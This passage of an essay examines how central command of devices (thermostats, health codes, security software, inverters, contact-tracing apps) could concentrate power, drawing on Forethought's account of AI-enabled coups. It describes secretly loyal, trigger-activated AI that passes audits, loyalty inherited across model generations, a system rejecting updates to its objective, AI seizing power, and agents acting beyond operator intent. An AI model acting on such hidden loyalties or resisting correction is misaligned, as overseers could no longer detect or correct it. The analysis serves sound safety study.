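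Xcel had a reasonable case for the lock. A reserve of 22,000 air conditioners is not much use if every customer can opt out on the hottest day, and a utility that can't meet demand may eventually have to cut off whole neighbourhoods. But the lock took away customers' right to refuse on the day they most wanted to use it. Being able to override their thermostats on earlier days had given them little idea of what the company would do in an emergency.

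On a more recent enrolment page, Xcel Energy promises that customers can opt out of "any event, any time". If that includes emergencies, the company has given up the power to stop customers from opting out, which it used in 2022.

### Health codes in Henan

During the COVID-19 pandemic, people in China had to show a coloured code on their phones to enter public places. A green code let them in, while a red code, meant for people who were infected or might be, barred them from public venues and transport. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, gave red codes to people who had no such connection to the virus. Four rural banks had frozen these people's savings in April, and many were travelling to the city to demand their money.

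China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* reports the official finding that officials turned the health codes of 1,317 customers red. Of these customers, 446 had arrived in Henan and scanned a venue's code, and the other 871 were outside the province. Feng Xianbin and Zhang Linlin, the head and deputy head of a department in the city's epidemic control centre, made the decision. They asked two other officials and a deputy manager at the city's data company to carry it out. The pair acted "without authorization", according to the announcement quoted in Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*.

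The officials needed only a list of bank customers and someone with access to the codes, not a new system or a model of society. The phones only displayed a different colour, but the rules for entering buildings and using transport meant that this colour restricted where people could go. Someone who ignored the app or threw away the phone would have had no green code to show. The three people who received the order carried it out, although they were in a better position to refuse than the phone owners were.

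One depositor in Zhengzhou told Sixth Tone that her code and those of four relatives registered in the same household turned red on 14 June. The codes turned green again that day, after intensive media coverage. The authorities later dismissed Feng from his party and government posts, demoted Zhang, and gave the other three demerits. The announcement did not explain how the officials had obtained the banks' customer data.

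Three weeks after the punishments, some depositors saw red codes again. Sixth Tone interviewed nine of them, from different provinces, for *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022). One said that about 400 people had planned to arrive in Zhengzhou that day. The city's data bureau blamed technical problems during an upgrade the night before and said it had fixed them by 8 a.m. Another depositor said her code turned green within minutes of her calling the city's hotline. The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove that anyone gave a new order. If the bureau was right, the error affected the same group of people as before, which suggests that the system still treated them differently.

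This is the clearest of these cases of repurposing, the use of a device system for a purpose other than the one that justified it. The public had accepted the codes as protection against a disease, and a few officials could use them against protesters without changing how the codes worked. The misuse ended because depositors could talk to journalists outside the city and because Feng and Zhang had superiors. A national government that misused the codes would have been harder to stop, and a top-level actor with worldwide control would have no superior.

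### A faulty update on millions of computers

The American company CrowdStrike sells security software that watches customers' computers for signs of attack, and regularly sends it new files describing what to look for. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released one of these files on 19 July 2024 at 04:09 UTC to gather data on possible new attack techniques. The file caused the software to read memory outside the permitted range, which crashed Windows.

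CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27 UTC, after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. By then it had affected computers worldwide. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number of affected Windows devices at 8.5 million, less than 1% of the total. TechTarget reported that the outage halted airline services and disrupted healthcare organisations and government agencies. Few home users buy CrowdStrike's software, which kept the percentage small, but many large organisations do.

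The company could reach more than 8.5 million computers. That figure excludes computers that were switched off or offline during those 78 minutes, and those running macOS or Linux.

Customers could choose to receive new versions of CrowdStrike's software after others had tried them. But this setting did not apply to the files that described new threats, so customers who had chosen to wait received the faulty file along with everyone else. CrowdStrike later promised to release such files in stages and give customers more control over when they arrived.

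Withdrawing the file after little more than an hour prevented further crashes but did not repair the computers that had already failed. Technicians had to restart many of them by hand. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of its Windows sensors, the programs on customers' machines, were online again by 24 July. The figure reached about 99% on 29 July, ten days after the mistake, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The remaining gap is within the usual weekly variation.

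The outage shows the scale of the danger that Schäfer saw in a central control room for the electricity grid. When many organisations depend on the same supplier, a single failure at that supplier can stop them all at once. Because the outage was unintentional, it isn't evidence of how a supplier would use such reach on purpose.

### Locked vehicles

Manufacturers and dealers can also disable machines after selling them. In May 2022, CNN reported that Russian troops had taken 27 pieces of farm machinery, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. Some went more than 1,000 kilometres to Chechnya, where the thieves discovered that the machines had been locked remotely. CNN's source for the account, a businessman it did not name, said the thieves were looking for a way around the lock and could still sell the machines for parts.

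Few people outside Russia objected to that use of the lock, but it would work just as well against a farmer who had fallen out with the dealer as against a thief.

A case in Austin, Texas, shows how an unauthorized person can take control of devices commanded from one place. A car dealership had fitted customers' cars with a device that could stop the engine from starting or sound the horn if the customer missed a payment. Wired reported that in 2010 police arrested a former employee whom they accused of logging in with a colleague's account and using the system against more than 100 customers. The drivers could do little except disconnect the battery or have the car towed. The interference stopped when the dealership changed its staff's passwords. If the police were right, the former employee needed one working password and no great technical skill.

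In 2025, Ruter, the public transport authority for the Oslo area, tested a Chinese-made Yutong bus and a Dutch-made VDL bus inside a mine, where outside signals could not interfere. It found that Yutong had remote access to its bus for software updates and diagnostics, including to the battery and power supply systems. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not receive updates remotely. Ruter found no sign that Yutong had misused its access, and noted that an operator could cut the connection by removing the SIM card, though this would also stop the updates.

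### Solar inverters and a cyberattack in Poland

An inverter converts a solar panel's current into the form the grid uses. Many inverters connect to the internet so that manufacturers can update and monitor them. In May 2025, Reuters reported that American experts had taken apart some Chinese-made inverters and found communication devices that did not appear in the product documents. One of its sources said that some batteries also contained such devices, including cellular radios. Such a radio could let someone bypass the firewall that an electricity company uses to block outside connections. Reuters relied on two unnamed people, who did not identify the manufacturers or say how many products the experts had examined.

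In August of that year, the US Federal Highway Administration repeated the warning for solar-powered road equipment and advised operators to scan it for hidden radios, Reuters later reported. The warning showed that the agency took the findings seriously, but it did not establish who had installed the radios or why. A manufacturer might add one for maintenance and fail to document it. Neither report described anyone using a hidden radio to switch off equipment.

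There is better evidence that someone has disabled inverters without using hidden parts. According to Reuters, someone switched off inverters in the United States and elsewhere from China in November 2024. The incident led to a commercial dispute between two suppliers, Sol-Ark and Deye. Reuters could not determine how many inverters were involved. A supplier can send such a command over an ordinary internet connection, so owners who had checked their equipment for secret radios would have found nothing wrong.

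More is at risk as more equipment can be controlled remotely. Froggatt and Quiggin (2018), in *The Power of Flexibility*, estimated that by 2030 smart charging of electric cars in the UK could be equivalent to 18% of the country's generating capacity at the time. They expected technology companies and carmakers to compete with utilities for this business, and called for security standards for connected appliances. If the chargers were divided among several companies, no single company would control the full 18%.

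A January 2026 report by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, describes an attack on 29 December 2025. The attackers broke into systems at about 30 wind and solar farms and damaged the equipment that let grid operators communicate with the farms. They also attacked a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. Weak protection, including default passwords on some equipment, made this easier.

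The operators lost contact with the wind and solar farms, but the farms kept producing electricity because their equipment could run without instructions from outside. This limited the harm, since farms that needed contact with the centre to run would have gone offline. At the heating plant, security software blocked the attackers' attempt to destroy data, and customers kept their heat. The attackers might have done more damage if they had learned to operate the farms instead of breaking the connection.

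### Stopping machines and steering them

In most of these cases, the order was to stop or refuse something, which requires very little knowledge. CrowdStrike's file crashed airline computers without the company needing to know how to run an airline. The difficulty of centralizing local knowledge, which Hayek described, therefore offers no protection against an actor who only wants to shut things down.

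Directing the same machines toward a complicated goal is much harder. An actor who wanted to use the airlines' computers to reduce emissions would need to understand timetables, crews and passengers, and get each airline's own software to carry out the plan. Of the cases so far, Xcel's came closest to this kind of control, because the company held thousands of homes near a chosen temperature to keep demand within supply. But it pursued only one goal, with one kind of device, for a few hours.

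Nobody in these cases tried to make all kinds of devices serve the same objective. Xcel's power over air conditioners in Denver was separate from Feng and Zhang's power over health codes. This fits the expectation in Schneier on Security that large companies and governments would each control parts of the connected world. Adding up the devices in all these cases would therefore overstate any one actor's reach. The CrowdStrike outage comes closest to showing reach across many sectors, since one company's software ran inside airlines, hospitals and government offices.

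Formal command of many agents also does not guarantee that they will obey. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that AI agents under test at OpenAI had acted outside their operator's intentions in July.

These cases don't show how common such misuse is, because they are the ones people noticed. A locked thermostat displays a message, and an airport outage makes the news. If a utility kept one district half a degree warmer than another every summer, residents would have no obvious way to find out. They would also have no obvious way to detect steering by price, as with the third home on the shared power line.

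### Contact tracing with and without a centre

The pandemic also produced something close to a natural experiment in system design. In 2020, governments wanted phone apps that would warn people who had spent time near someone with COVID-19. The main designs all used Bluetooth, a short-range radio, to let phones exchange codes, but they differed in where the codes were matched.

Suppose two strangers, Maya and Tom, sit together on a bus for half an hour. Their phones exchange codes, and two days later Maya tests positive. In a centralised system, her phone uploads the codes it has received, including Tom's. The health authority's server works out which phone sent Tom's code, estimates his risk and sends him a warning.

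In a decentralised system, Maya's phone instead uploads the keys from which it generated its own codes. Every phone using the app regularly downloads the keys of people who have tested positive. Tom's phone recreates Maya's codes from her keys, matches some of them to codes it received on the bus, and warns him, without the server receiving any record that the two met.

| | Centralised | Decentralised |
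|---|---|---|
| What an infected user's phone uploads | Codes it received | Keys for the codes it sent |
| Where the matching happens | On the authority's server | On each phone |
| Whether the server can see who met whom | Yes | No |
| Who decides which contacts count as risky | The authority | The authority, within limits set by Apple and Google |

The British government first chose the centralised design and began a trial on the Isle of Wight in May 2020. It had good reasons. Data on patterns of contact, held on a central server, can help epidemiologists find outbreaks and can be used to detect people who send false reports. Officials also wanted to warn contacts as soon as somebody reported symptoms, without waiting for a test result, which risked false alarms and made central checks more useful. Critics, including more than 170 British security and privacy researchers who signed an open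 letter, warned that the government could later use the data for surveillance.

The app failed for a more basic reason. Apple limits how apps use Bluetooth in the background, to save power and protect privacy. When the government abandoned the design on 18 June, it said the app had detected only 4% of iPhones in tests, compared with 75% of Android phones. An app based on technology from Apple and Google had detected 99% of phones, although it was not yet good at estimating distances. The Health Secretary, Matt Hancock, complained that Apple would not change its system.

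The two designs didn't have the same access to Bluetooth, so comparing them doesn't show that a central server is worse at finding infections. The centralised app had to work within Apple's restrictions, while Apple and Google built the decentralised system into their phones' operating systems.

France kept its centralised app and faced a similar obstacle after Apple declined to relax the restriction. According to the French government, people downloaded the app about 1.9 million times in its first three weeks, but only 68 users reported an infection and 14 received a warning. Few people in France were catching the virus at the time, so the phones' restrictions can't fully explain these low numbers.

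Singapore's experience supports the critics' worry about repurposing. Its TraceTogether app stored records of contacts on each user's phone and sent them to the health ministry if the user became infected. Ministers had said the data would be used only for contact tracing. In January 2021, when nearly four-fifths of residents were using the app or a portable token, the government told parliament that police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations. Police had already sought the data in a murder case. After public criticism, parliament passed a law in February that limited police access to seven categories of serious crime.

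Unlike the officials in Zhengzhou, the police in Singapore acted under existing law and had a legitimate purpose. But both governments recruited users for one purpose and then used the system for another. A decentralised app offers some protection because the server holds no list of contacts for the police to request, though they could still try to examine an individual phone.

### What the decentralised app achieved

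England and Wales launched their decentralised app on 24 September 2020. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 app* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) studied its effects up to the end of 2020. The app had about 16.5 million regular users, 28% of the population, and sent about 1.7 million warnings. Around 6% of those warned later reported a positive test, similar to the rate for manual contact tracing.

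The researchers estimated the number of infections prevented in two ways. First, they calculated how many of the people warned were likely to be infected, how early the warnings arrived and how many people stayed at home. This gave 284,000 cases (plausible range 108,000 to 450,000). Second, they compared neighbouring areas where different shares of the population used the app. This gave 594,000 (range 317,000 to 914,000).

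Each method has a weakness. The calculation depends on how well people followed the advice, which the app did not record. In the comparison of areas, people may also have been more careful in other ways where more of them installed the app. The researchers adjusted for factors such as wealth and whether an area was rural, but they couldn't rule this out. The estimates differ by a factor of two, but both suggest that the app prevented many infections.

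*Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales throughout its first year* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023) extended the analysis and estimated that the app prevented about a million cases and 9,600 deaths, with a range for deaths from 4,600 to 13,000. A system can therefore change what millions of people do, and probably save lives, without a central record of who met whom. However, because the app reported only limited, anonymous data, researchers had to work with totals for whole areas and could not follow individual chains of infection.

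The government still controlled the rules that each phone used to decide whether a contact was risky enough for a warning. In the week to 21 July 2021, the app sent nearly 690,000 warnings in England and Wales, and employers complained that too many staff were staying at home. In early August, the government changed one of those rules so that when someone tested positive without symptoms, the app looked for contacts from the previous two days instead of five.

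That change altered how many people received the app's warning to stay at home, even though all the matching still took place on their own phones. The designer in Wolpert and Tumer's work had the same kind of control over scattered agents. But the app's warnings were advice with no legal force. Unlike the thermostat owners in Colorado and the depositors in Henan, the app's users could ignore the warnings or delete the app.

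### The terms set by Apple and Google

Moving the matching onto phones reduced what governments could see, but it increased their dependence on Apple and Google, which make the phones' operating systems. The companies allowed only public health authorities to build apps with their contact-tracing technology, usually one per country. They required the apps to get each user's consent and barred them from collecting location data. Germany's government had favoured a centralised app but switched to the companies' model in April 2020, after Apple would not support its original plan.

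The British government ran into these terms again in April 2021, as shops in England were reopening. The app already let people scan a poster at the entrance to a shop or restaurant, and it kept a record of the visit on their phone. The government wanted an update to ask users who tested positive to share that record, so that it could warn others who had been there. Apple and Google blocked the update because their terms prohibited collecting location data. The earlier version stayed available, and the government had to postpone the change. Scotland had avoided the problem by using a separate app for venue visits.

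The government's plan would have let users refuse to share their records, so the companies removed a choice some people might have wanted to make. But a firm rule is easier to trust than a series of exceptions, and Singapore had just shown how quickly an exception could appear. Apple and Google could also argue that they had to apply the same rule everywhere, including in countries whose governments would have used location data against their critics.

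No electorate had approved the rule, whatever its merits, and the governments concerned could not overrule it in time. A law might have forced Apple and Google to give way, but passing one takes months, and the companies needed only a decision by their reviewers to block an app. They used their position to limit what governments could do with phones rather than to direct the phones toward an objective of their own, but they had chosen those limits themselves and could have chosen others.

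## Political science: how command over devices becomes power over people

Apple and Google could hold back the British update because their own reviewers applied the companies' rules. Anyone in charge depends on other people in this way. A king needs soldiers, officials and workers to collect taxes, guard a border and arrest his opponents, and they can ask for something in return or refuse.

### Whose support a ruler needs

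In 2003 the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out selectorate theory, which describes this dependence. The selectorate is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in power. It can include millions of voters in a democracy, and perhaps a few generals and police chiefs in a dictatorship. In the Congo under King Leopold II of Belgium, the winning coalition was the Force Publique, the armed men who kept his system of exploitation going.

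Leaders can reward supporters privately, with money or jobs, or provide public goods such as clean water, which benefit everyone. The number of supporters a leader needs affects which is cheaper. Suppose a point spent on water gives each resident a benefit worth 0.01 points, while a point paid in cash is split among the supporters. With 10 supporters, each gets 0.1 points from the cash, so the leader pays cash. With 1,000, each gets only 0.001, so water is the better way to keep them. The two are equal at 100 supporters. A leader who needs 1,000 supporters will therefore supply water even if he doesn't care about the other residents.

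A small coalition is also more loyal when the leader could replace its members from a large pool. Suppose a rival will pick ten supporters at random from a selectorate of 1,000. Someone who helps the rival take over has a 1% chance of joining the new coalition. If the rival needed 600 supporters, the chance would be 60%, and switching sides would be much less risky.

These groups are hard to count. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, a critique of the theory, questions how useful its main concepts are in authoritarian systems where formal rules for changing leaders don't exist or don't matter. If nobody knows who is entitled to choose the next dictator, the selectorate has no clear size. The theory is more convincing as an account of incentives than as a way to measure regimes.

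People outside the coalition also have some power, because they can revolt. In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith consider how a leader can respond to this threat. The leader can restrict freedom of assembly and information, which makes a revolt harder to organise, or provide more public goods to calm people down. The choice depends partly on where the government gets its money. A government that relies on income tax has a reason to let people communicate, because otherwise they would earn less and pay less tax. A government that relies on oil lacks this reason, because its revenue doesn't depend on what people earn.

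### When machines carry out the orders

Suppose a mayor wants to cut off the heat to a district that voted against him. Without remote control, he needs engineers to close the valves, managers to approve the work, and police to deal with the protests, perhaps 100 people in all. If each of them has a 1% chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that everybody obeys is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. If he needs only five people in a control room, the chance is 95%. In Henan, two officials needed three others to turn the depositors' health codes red.

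Real refusals aren't independent, because one engineer's refusal can encourage others. A mayor can often replace the first person who says no. But when an order passes through fewer people, fewer have a chance to stop it or tell a journalist.

Automation could then weaken even people who never receive an order. A strike by heating engineers has little effect if machines can maintain the network. If machines also do most other work, the city no longer needs the district's labour or the taxes on its wages. The mayor could eventually replace his closest allies too. In selectorate theory's terms, the winning coalition would shrink toward the few people who can change the machines' instructions.

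This process is far from complete in any of the cases described earlier. People still build the devices, repair them and supply their electricity. Machines may also fail to do what their operator wants, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Engineers can also design machines to reject certain orders. A control system that rejected any order to cut off a district in winter might protect residents better than a frightened official, provided the mayor couldn't have it reprogrammed.

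### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the most detailed account of how automation could let a few people take over a country. They consider AI systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. Their argument depends on capabilities well beyond those of the systems available at the time.

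There were more than 200 successful military coups between 1950 and 2010. Some needed only a few battalions because the rest of the army didn't intervene. Established democracies rarely have coups, since soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. Military robots would remove this protection if they obeyed one person.

That obedience could be open. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country facing a dangerous rival quickly buys robots to replace soldiers. Developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't specify which takes priority when the two conflict. As a result, the robots will carry out illegal orders in some situations. The developers never intended to enable a coup, but the head of state benefits from their omission.

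An AI system could also be secretly loyal to someone, while appearing to serve the institution that uses it. A simple formula shows why this would be hard to discover by testing:

$$U_{\text{actual}} = U_{\text{published}} + T \times L$$

Here $L$ is how well an outcome serves the hidden master, and $T$ is zero until a secret signal arrives, then becomes very large. An ordinary test doesn't include the signal, so the system behaves exactly as its published objective requires. An auditor who only watches its behaviour learns nothing about $L$ unless they find the signal.

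Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", AI models that conceal a goal until they can act on it. However, Forethought considered the deception possible in 2025 basic and easy to detect, and thought that adding it to a prominent system would take too much work to go unnoticed. It expects this to change if AI systems take over AI development. A chief executive could tell obedient systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive, and that generation could do the same to its successors. Military systems designed by a later generation might inherit the loyalty even if army inspectors tested them thoroughly.

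The remaining route is exclusive access to the most capable AI. Rising costs could reduce the number of companies able to develop it, and a government might merge those left into one project for security reasons. Within a project, executives might replace their researchers with AI systems and keep the best models for themselves. With a large advantage in hacking, they could then take over the army's existing robots, or they could design and build weapons in secret. They could also use the AI to win elections through ordinary campaigning and gradually remove checks on their power.

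These routes can reinforce one another. For example, openly obedient systems inside a company can help its chief executive insert secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the best AI can keep auditors from finding those loyalties.

### What a central objective would add

A central objective would contribute to each route differently.

| Route | What central command of devices provides | What the actor still needs |
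|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty to one leader | Many devices that serve one objective | The power to change the objective alone, and some means of using force |
| Secret loyalty | A way to reach every device with one update | A hidden goal that survives inspection |
| Exclusive access | Very little | AI much more capable than anyone else's |

When devices all serve one objective, whoever can change that objective controls them. If one person can change it, the devices have the open loyalty that Forethought describes, whether or not anyone planned a coup. If a change requires a vote in parliament, control depends on a procedure that a would-be dictator first has to get around.

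Command over heaters and cars gives an actor less power than command over soldiers. The actor can leave people's homes without heat and keep them from travelling, which may be enough to break a protest. To hold a parliament building or arrest legislators, the actor also needs armed machines or people willing to use force.

Exclusive access to superhuman AI mostly affects the second premise, an earlier step in the argument, because it would help an actor gain command of devices. For example, someone with such an AI might be able to hack a city's heating network, though operating the network wouldn't give them the AI.

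Even when nobody can rewrite an objective, it matters who interprets it. Forethought discusses this problem in the written rules that developers train AI systems to follow, and finds a danger in each obvious solution. If the systems do what the author meant, the author's private intentions become binding, even those no other reader could guess. If the systems always defer to a committee, the committee could use them to take power. A supreme court can't do that today, because an army would probably ignore a ruling that gave the judges control of the whole government. If the systems interpret the text for themselves, someone may find a loophole. Forethought most firmly recommends testing both the rules and the systems on as many strange cases as possible before relying on them.

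### Rules, audits and several suppliers

Forethought's proposed safeguards include rules for AI systems, which should obey the law, refuse to help insert secret loyalties, and serve no party's interests when a government uses them. No single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup. A large group of robots might need approval from several officers, or different groups might report to different officers, so that a general still has to persuade human subordinates. More tentatively, Forethought suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens.

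Other measures would make these rules harder to evade. Auditors would inspect a model's internal workings, its training data and the code that produced it, as well as its behaviour. Developers would store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places, which would reveal any later change. Security would have to hold even against the company's most senior executives. Independent teams would try to break through all these protections before anyone with bad intentions did.

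The last group of safeguards gives more people the means to resist. Companies would tell legislators, auditors and many of their own employees what their systems can do, and would share access to the more powerful ones. Armies would buy AI from several suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one supplier's AI couldn't affect every weapon.

Using several suppliers can raise or lower the risk of a coup, depending on how the coup would work. Suppose each of three suppliers has an independent 10% chance of delivering compromised systems. The chance that at least two are compromised is 2.8%, and the chance that at least one is compromised is 27%, compared with 10% for a single supplier. Having three suppliers therefore helps if the uncompromised systems would stop the compromised ones, but increases the risk if a few battalions could succeed while the rest of the army stood by. Forethought points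 out that several suppliers also offer little protection if they all used the same company's AI to design their products.

Sharing access also carries a risk, because the more people have a powerful hacking tool, the more chances a criminal or foreign agent has to obtain it. Forethought would therefore share strategic advice widely but give hacking tools first to people who protect important systems, under supervision. It acknowledges that a single government project might reduce other dangers, such as theft and reckless competition between developers. It still advises against one unless those dangers make it necessary, since outsiders would find it very hard to audit a project with no equal.

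Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove safeguards, but expects some to survive because one side can't change a contract alone and people who would lose influence would resist. It also thinks many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. This is plausible for an executive who would never have planned a coup, but the safeguards give less protection against someone who has been preparing one for years.

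Requiring AI systems to obey the law has a similar weakness. It helps against a general who breaks the law, but much less against a government that changes the law first. A parliament could lawfully let the heating operator cut off people who took part in an unauthorised protest. Courts or a constitution might stop this, unless the government already controlled them.

In a podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar raised the more basic concern that some safeguards may only move power from one group to another. A well-meaning company might secretly add a way to disable its systems if a government misused them, and an audit for secret loyalties would remove that protection. Stronger government oversight of AI companies makes a coup by a company less likely, but gives officials more power that they could abuse. Tools that help citizens organise could also help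 people plotting a coup.

She compared the problem to framing the US Constitution, where each new check needed another to control it, until the system seemed balanced. For a network of devices, this suggests judging a safeguard by who gains from it. For example, whoever controls an emergency switch that stops every car at once might use it to end a coup, but could also use it to start one.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

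Forethought's scenarios concern future technology, but there is some evidence on whether existing AI helps a government prevent protest. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied government purchases of facial recognition in China. They combined nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with news-based records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020. Police and other security agencies signed 28,023 of the contracts with companies that make facial-recognition AI.

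Local police bought more of the technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, an administrative area below a province, was one standard deviation higher, purchases in the next quarter were about 0.2 standard deviations higher. (A standard deviation measures how widely a quantity varies.) Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, so the police were mostly reacting to it.

This makes it difficult to tell whether the technology works. If police buy it where people protest, a simple comparison might make it look as if cameras cause protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which the police can't influence. Rain or thunder can keep people at home, while extreme weather can cause hardship that brings them out. The researchers used a program to find which combinations of 18 weather measurements best predicted local unrest, taking into account whether there was unrest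 elsewhere in China that day. Then they checked whether the weather that usually goes with unrest had less effect where the police had already bought more AI.

One standard deviation more facial recognition reduced the effect of such weather on protests by about a quarter. A similar increase in the combined stock of facial recognition and high-resolution cameras reduced it by half or more. Cameras alone made no clear difference, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools. The result for other public bodies makes it less likely that the reductions merely reflect well-run or modern local governments having fewer protests.

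A year after buying the technology, the police also hired fewer new officers, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. Under selectorate theory, this is a small step in a worrying direction, because the government needed fewer people on the street to keep control, though it still needed the people at the desks.

Although the weather was close to random, the amount of AI each prefecture owned was not, so something else that changed along with the purchases could explain part of the result. The researchers tested two possibilities, earlier unrest and ambitious local politicians, and found that neither accounted for it. Two of their four main estimates for facial recognition alone are statistically significant only at the 10% level, a fairly weak standard. In the estimates that include cameras, prefectures with a larger combined stock had more unrest in average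 weather. They had less only when the weather was at least 0.4 standard deviations more favourable to unrest than average. Perhaps the police bought most where tension was already growing, but the study doesn't settle this.

Beraja and colleagues caution that they aren't claiming China owes its stability mainly to AI. Their evidence also concerns facial recognition, which police use to learn who attended a protest. Officers must then decide what to do with that information. Local governments bought their systems separately, and no single objective directed them all. The study supports the claim that AI can make protest less likely, but provides little evidence about what one actor could do with command over every device.

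The purchases also improved the technology. Within two years of a first security contract signed after unrest, companies had produced about 10 more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half. Many of these were for commercial customers. At least in this field, a government that buys tools of control can therefore help pay for better ones without slowing the rest of the industry.

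### Dependence without a coup

Power can also become concentrated without anyone seizing it. Suppose a household could leave the city's heating network and run its own boiler for an extra €200 a year. It will tolerate anything the operator does that bothers it less than losing that €200. As more homes join the network, boiler repair companies close and the gas supplier removes its pipes. Leaving now costs an extra €2,000 a year, so the operator can impose terms ten times as bad before the household leaves. Each closure may have been a sensible business decision. The gravitational pull that Cristianini and Scantamburlo describe could turn a useful service into power over its users in this way.

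Hadshar told Qureshi how something similar could happen to a whole society. Her main concern is that people would lose the influence they have through work. Even poor people have some influence over employers and governments because they can withhold their labour, but they would lose it if AI could do everything of economic value. A billionaire today has to find, persuade and organise human workers, which is slow and has limits. With enough computing power, the same person could copy an AI worker millions of times. Governments might also come to rely on taxing AI companies instead of wages, and would then have less reason to care whether citizens prosper. Political scientists call a comparable effect of oil and minerals the resource curse.

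Information could have a similar effect. Hadshar expects events to move so fast that journalists, judges and officials can't keep up without AI systems to identify what deserves attention. If those systems favor their owners, the people who should check the owners' power may not notice what is happening. When Qureshi asked why anyone would trust an AI system's account of powerful people, Hadshar replied that people had learned to believe much of what they read on the internet. She added that very bad AI might do less harm because people would stop using it.

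Qureshi also doubted that citizens of a democracy would give up rights earlier generations had fought for. Hadshar agreed that countries such as the United States would probably keep the vote. In her scenario, small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of AI systems run by large technology companies. The candidates then compete to offer the most generous state payments. Voters are comfortable and mostly content, while a few people decide foreign policy, investment and what the public hears.

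All this depends on AI replacing most or all human work. Hadshar said that if AI stayed as capable as it was in late 2025, she would expect only moderate concentration of power, of a kind seen before. Even with full automation, the comparison with oil isn't decisive. Norway has earned large sums from oil and remained a democracy, which suggests that institutions built before the money arrives can survive it. The majority could also act while it still has influence, for example by giving every citizen a share in the AI companies.

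Almost everyone would lose from an extreme concentration of power, including many people who are powerful today. Hadshar considers this the strongest objection to her view, and thinks AI could help large numbers of people act together. But she adds that they might act too late. Wars or mass unemployment could distract them, growing wealth could buy off influential people, and a permanent shift in power might at first look much like ordinary corruption.

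In this scenario, nobody has to write a global utility function. Several companies with different aims could each make people dependent on them.

### Objectives that outlive their authors

Dictators grow old, and their deaths often set off a struggle among possible successors. Lock-in would require some way to prevent these opportunities for change. Under lock-in, a ruler may become impossible to remove but remain free to change the objective, or the objective may become fixed, so that even the person who wrote it can no longer change it.

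AI could keep an objective in force after the person who set it dies. Forethought suggests that coup leaders might use AI systems to preserve and pursue their goals far into the future. Each generation of systems could pass the objective to the next, just as it could pass on a secret loyalty, so no human successor would need to share the original leader's beliefs.

An objective can also give a system a reason to resist changes to that objective. Suppose a heating centre's objective is hallway temperature, and its founder realises that bedrooms matter more. Measured by the current objective, the centre's predicted future score is 9 if it keeps that objective and 6 if it accepts the founder's new one. A system that judged the update by its current objective would reject it. An ordinary thermostat can't do this because it can't consider whether to accept a new set-point. The danger arises only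 if the system can plan ahead and block the change. Even then, designers might prevent it by treating updates as commands that the objective doesn't score.

Past regimes also ended because they had rivals. Other powers conquered Nazi Germany, and the Soviet Union lost a long competition with differently organised countries. Hadshar observes that a single world power would face neither threat, the same point Bostrom made about a bad singleton. She adds that lock-in might not need a world government. If AI systems could enforce agreements forever, several powers might permanently divide the world's resources among themselves. She doesn't claim that such enforcement will be technically possible.

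Many things could still break a lock-in. Members of a small ruling group may disagree, and each may control some of the machines. Hardware wears out, and replacing it requires working mines, factories and power stations. An objective written for one century may be ambiguous in the next, so that systems interpret it differently and come into conflict. The AI may also have goals of its own. Forethought warns that a coup leader might unknowingly rely on AI systems that later take power for themselves. This would end the leader's rule without restoring anyone else's freedom.

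A low risk of collapse each year isn't enough to make a regime permanent. If the risk is 1% a year, a regime has about a 37% chance of lasting a century and a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand years. To last indefinitely, it would have to keep reducing the risk. A regime that learned from each crisis might manage this for a time, but nobody has shown how it could protect itself against dangers it hadn't foreseen.

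### How much permanence requires

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, offer a useful test for such claims. Their paper, from October 2026, breaks each route to catastrophe into steps and asks for separate evidence at every step. They define permanent human disempowerment as a state in which humanity has lost meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation, along with every realistic way to regain it. For the gradual route, they describe this sequence:

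1. People transfer important decisions to AI systems.
2. They lose meaningful control over what happens.
3. They lose every realistic way to restore that control.
4. The loss becomes permanent.

Sienicki and Sienicki stress that delegation alone doesn't lead to this outcome, because people may still have the right to decide, other systems to use, and institutions that can change the arrangement. The same reasoning applies to concentration of power, since an actor that controls every heater in a city may still lose an election or a court case.

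The evidence for the first step is good, since people already let companies and governments control their thermostats and phones. The evidence for the second is weaker and comes from partial cases. The depositors in Henan lost control over where they could go, but only until journalists and higher officials intervened. The Chinese procurement study suggests that AI can reduce protest, though it doesn't show that people lost every other means of influence. No case comes close to the third step, and the arguments for it assume that future AI could replace nearly all human cooperation and that there is no outside rival.

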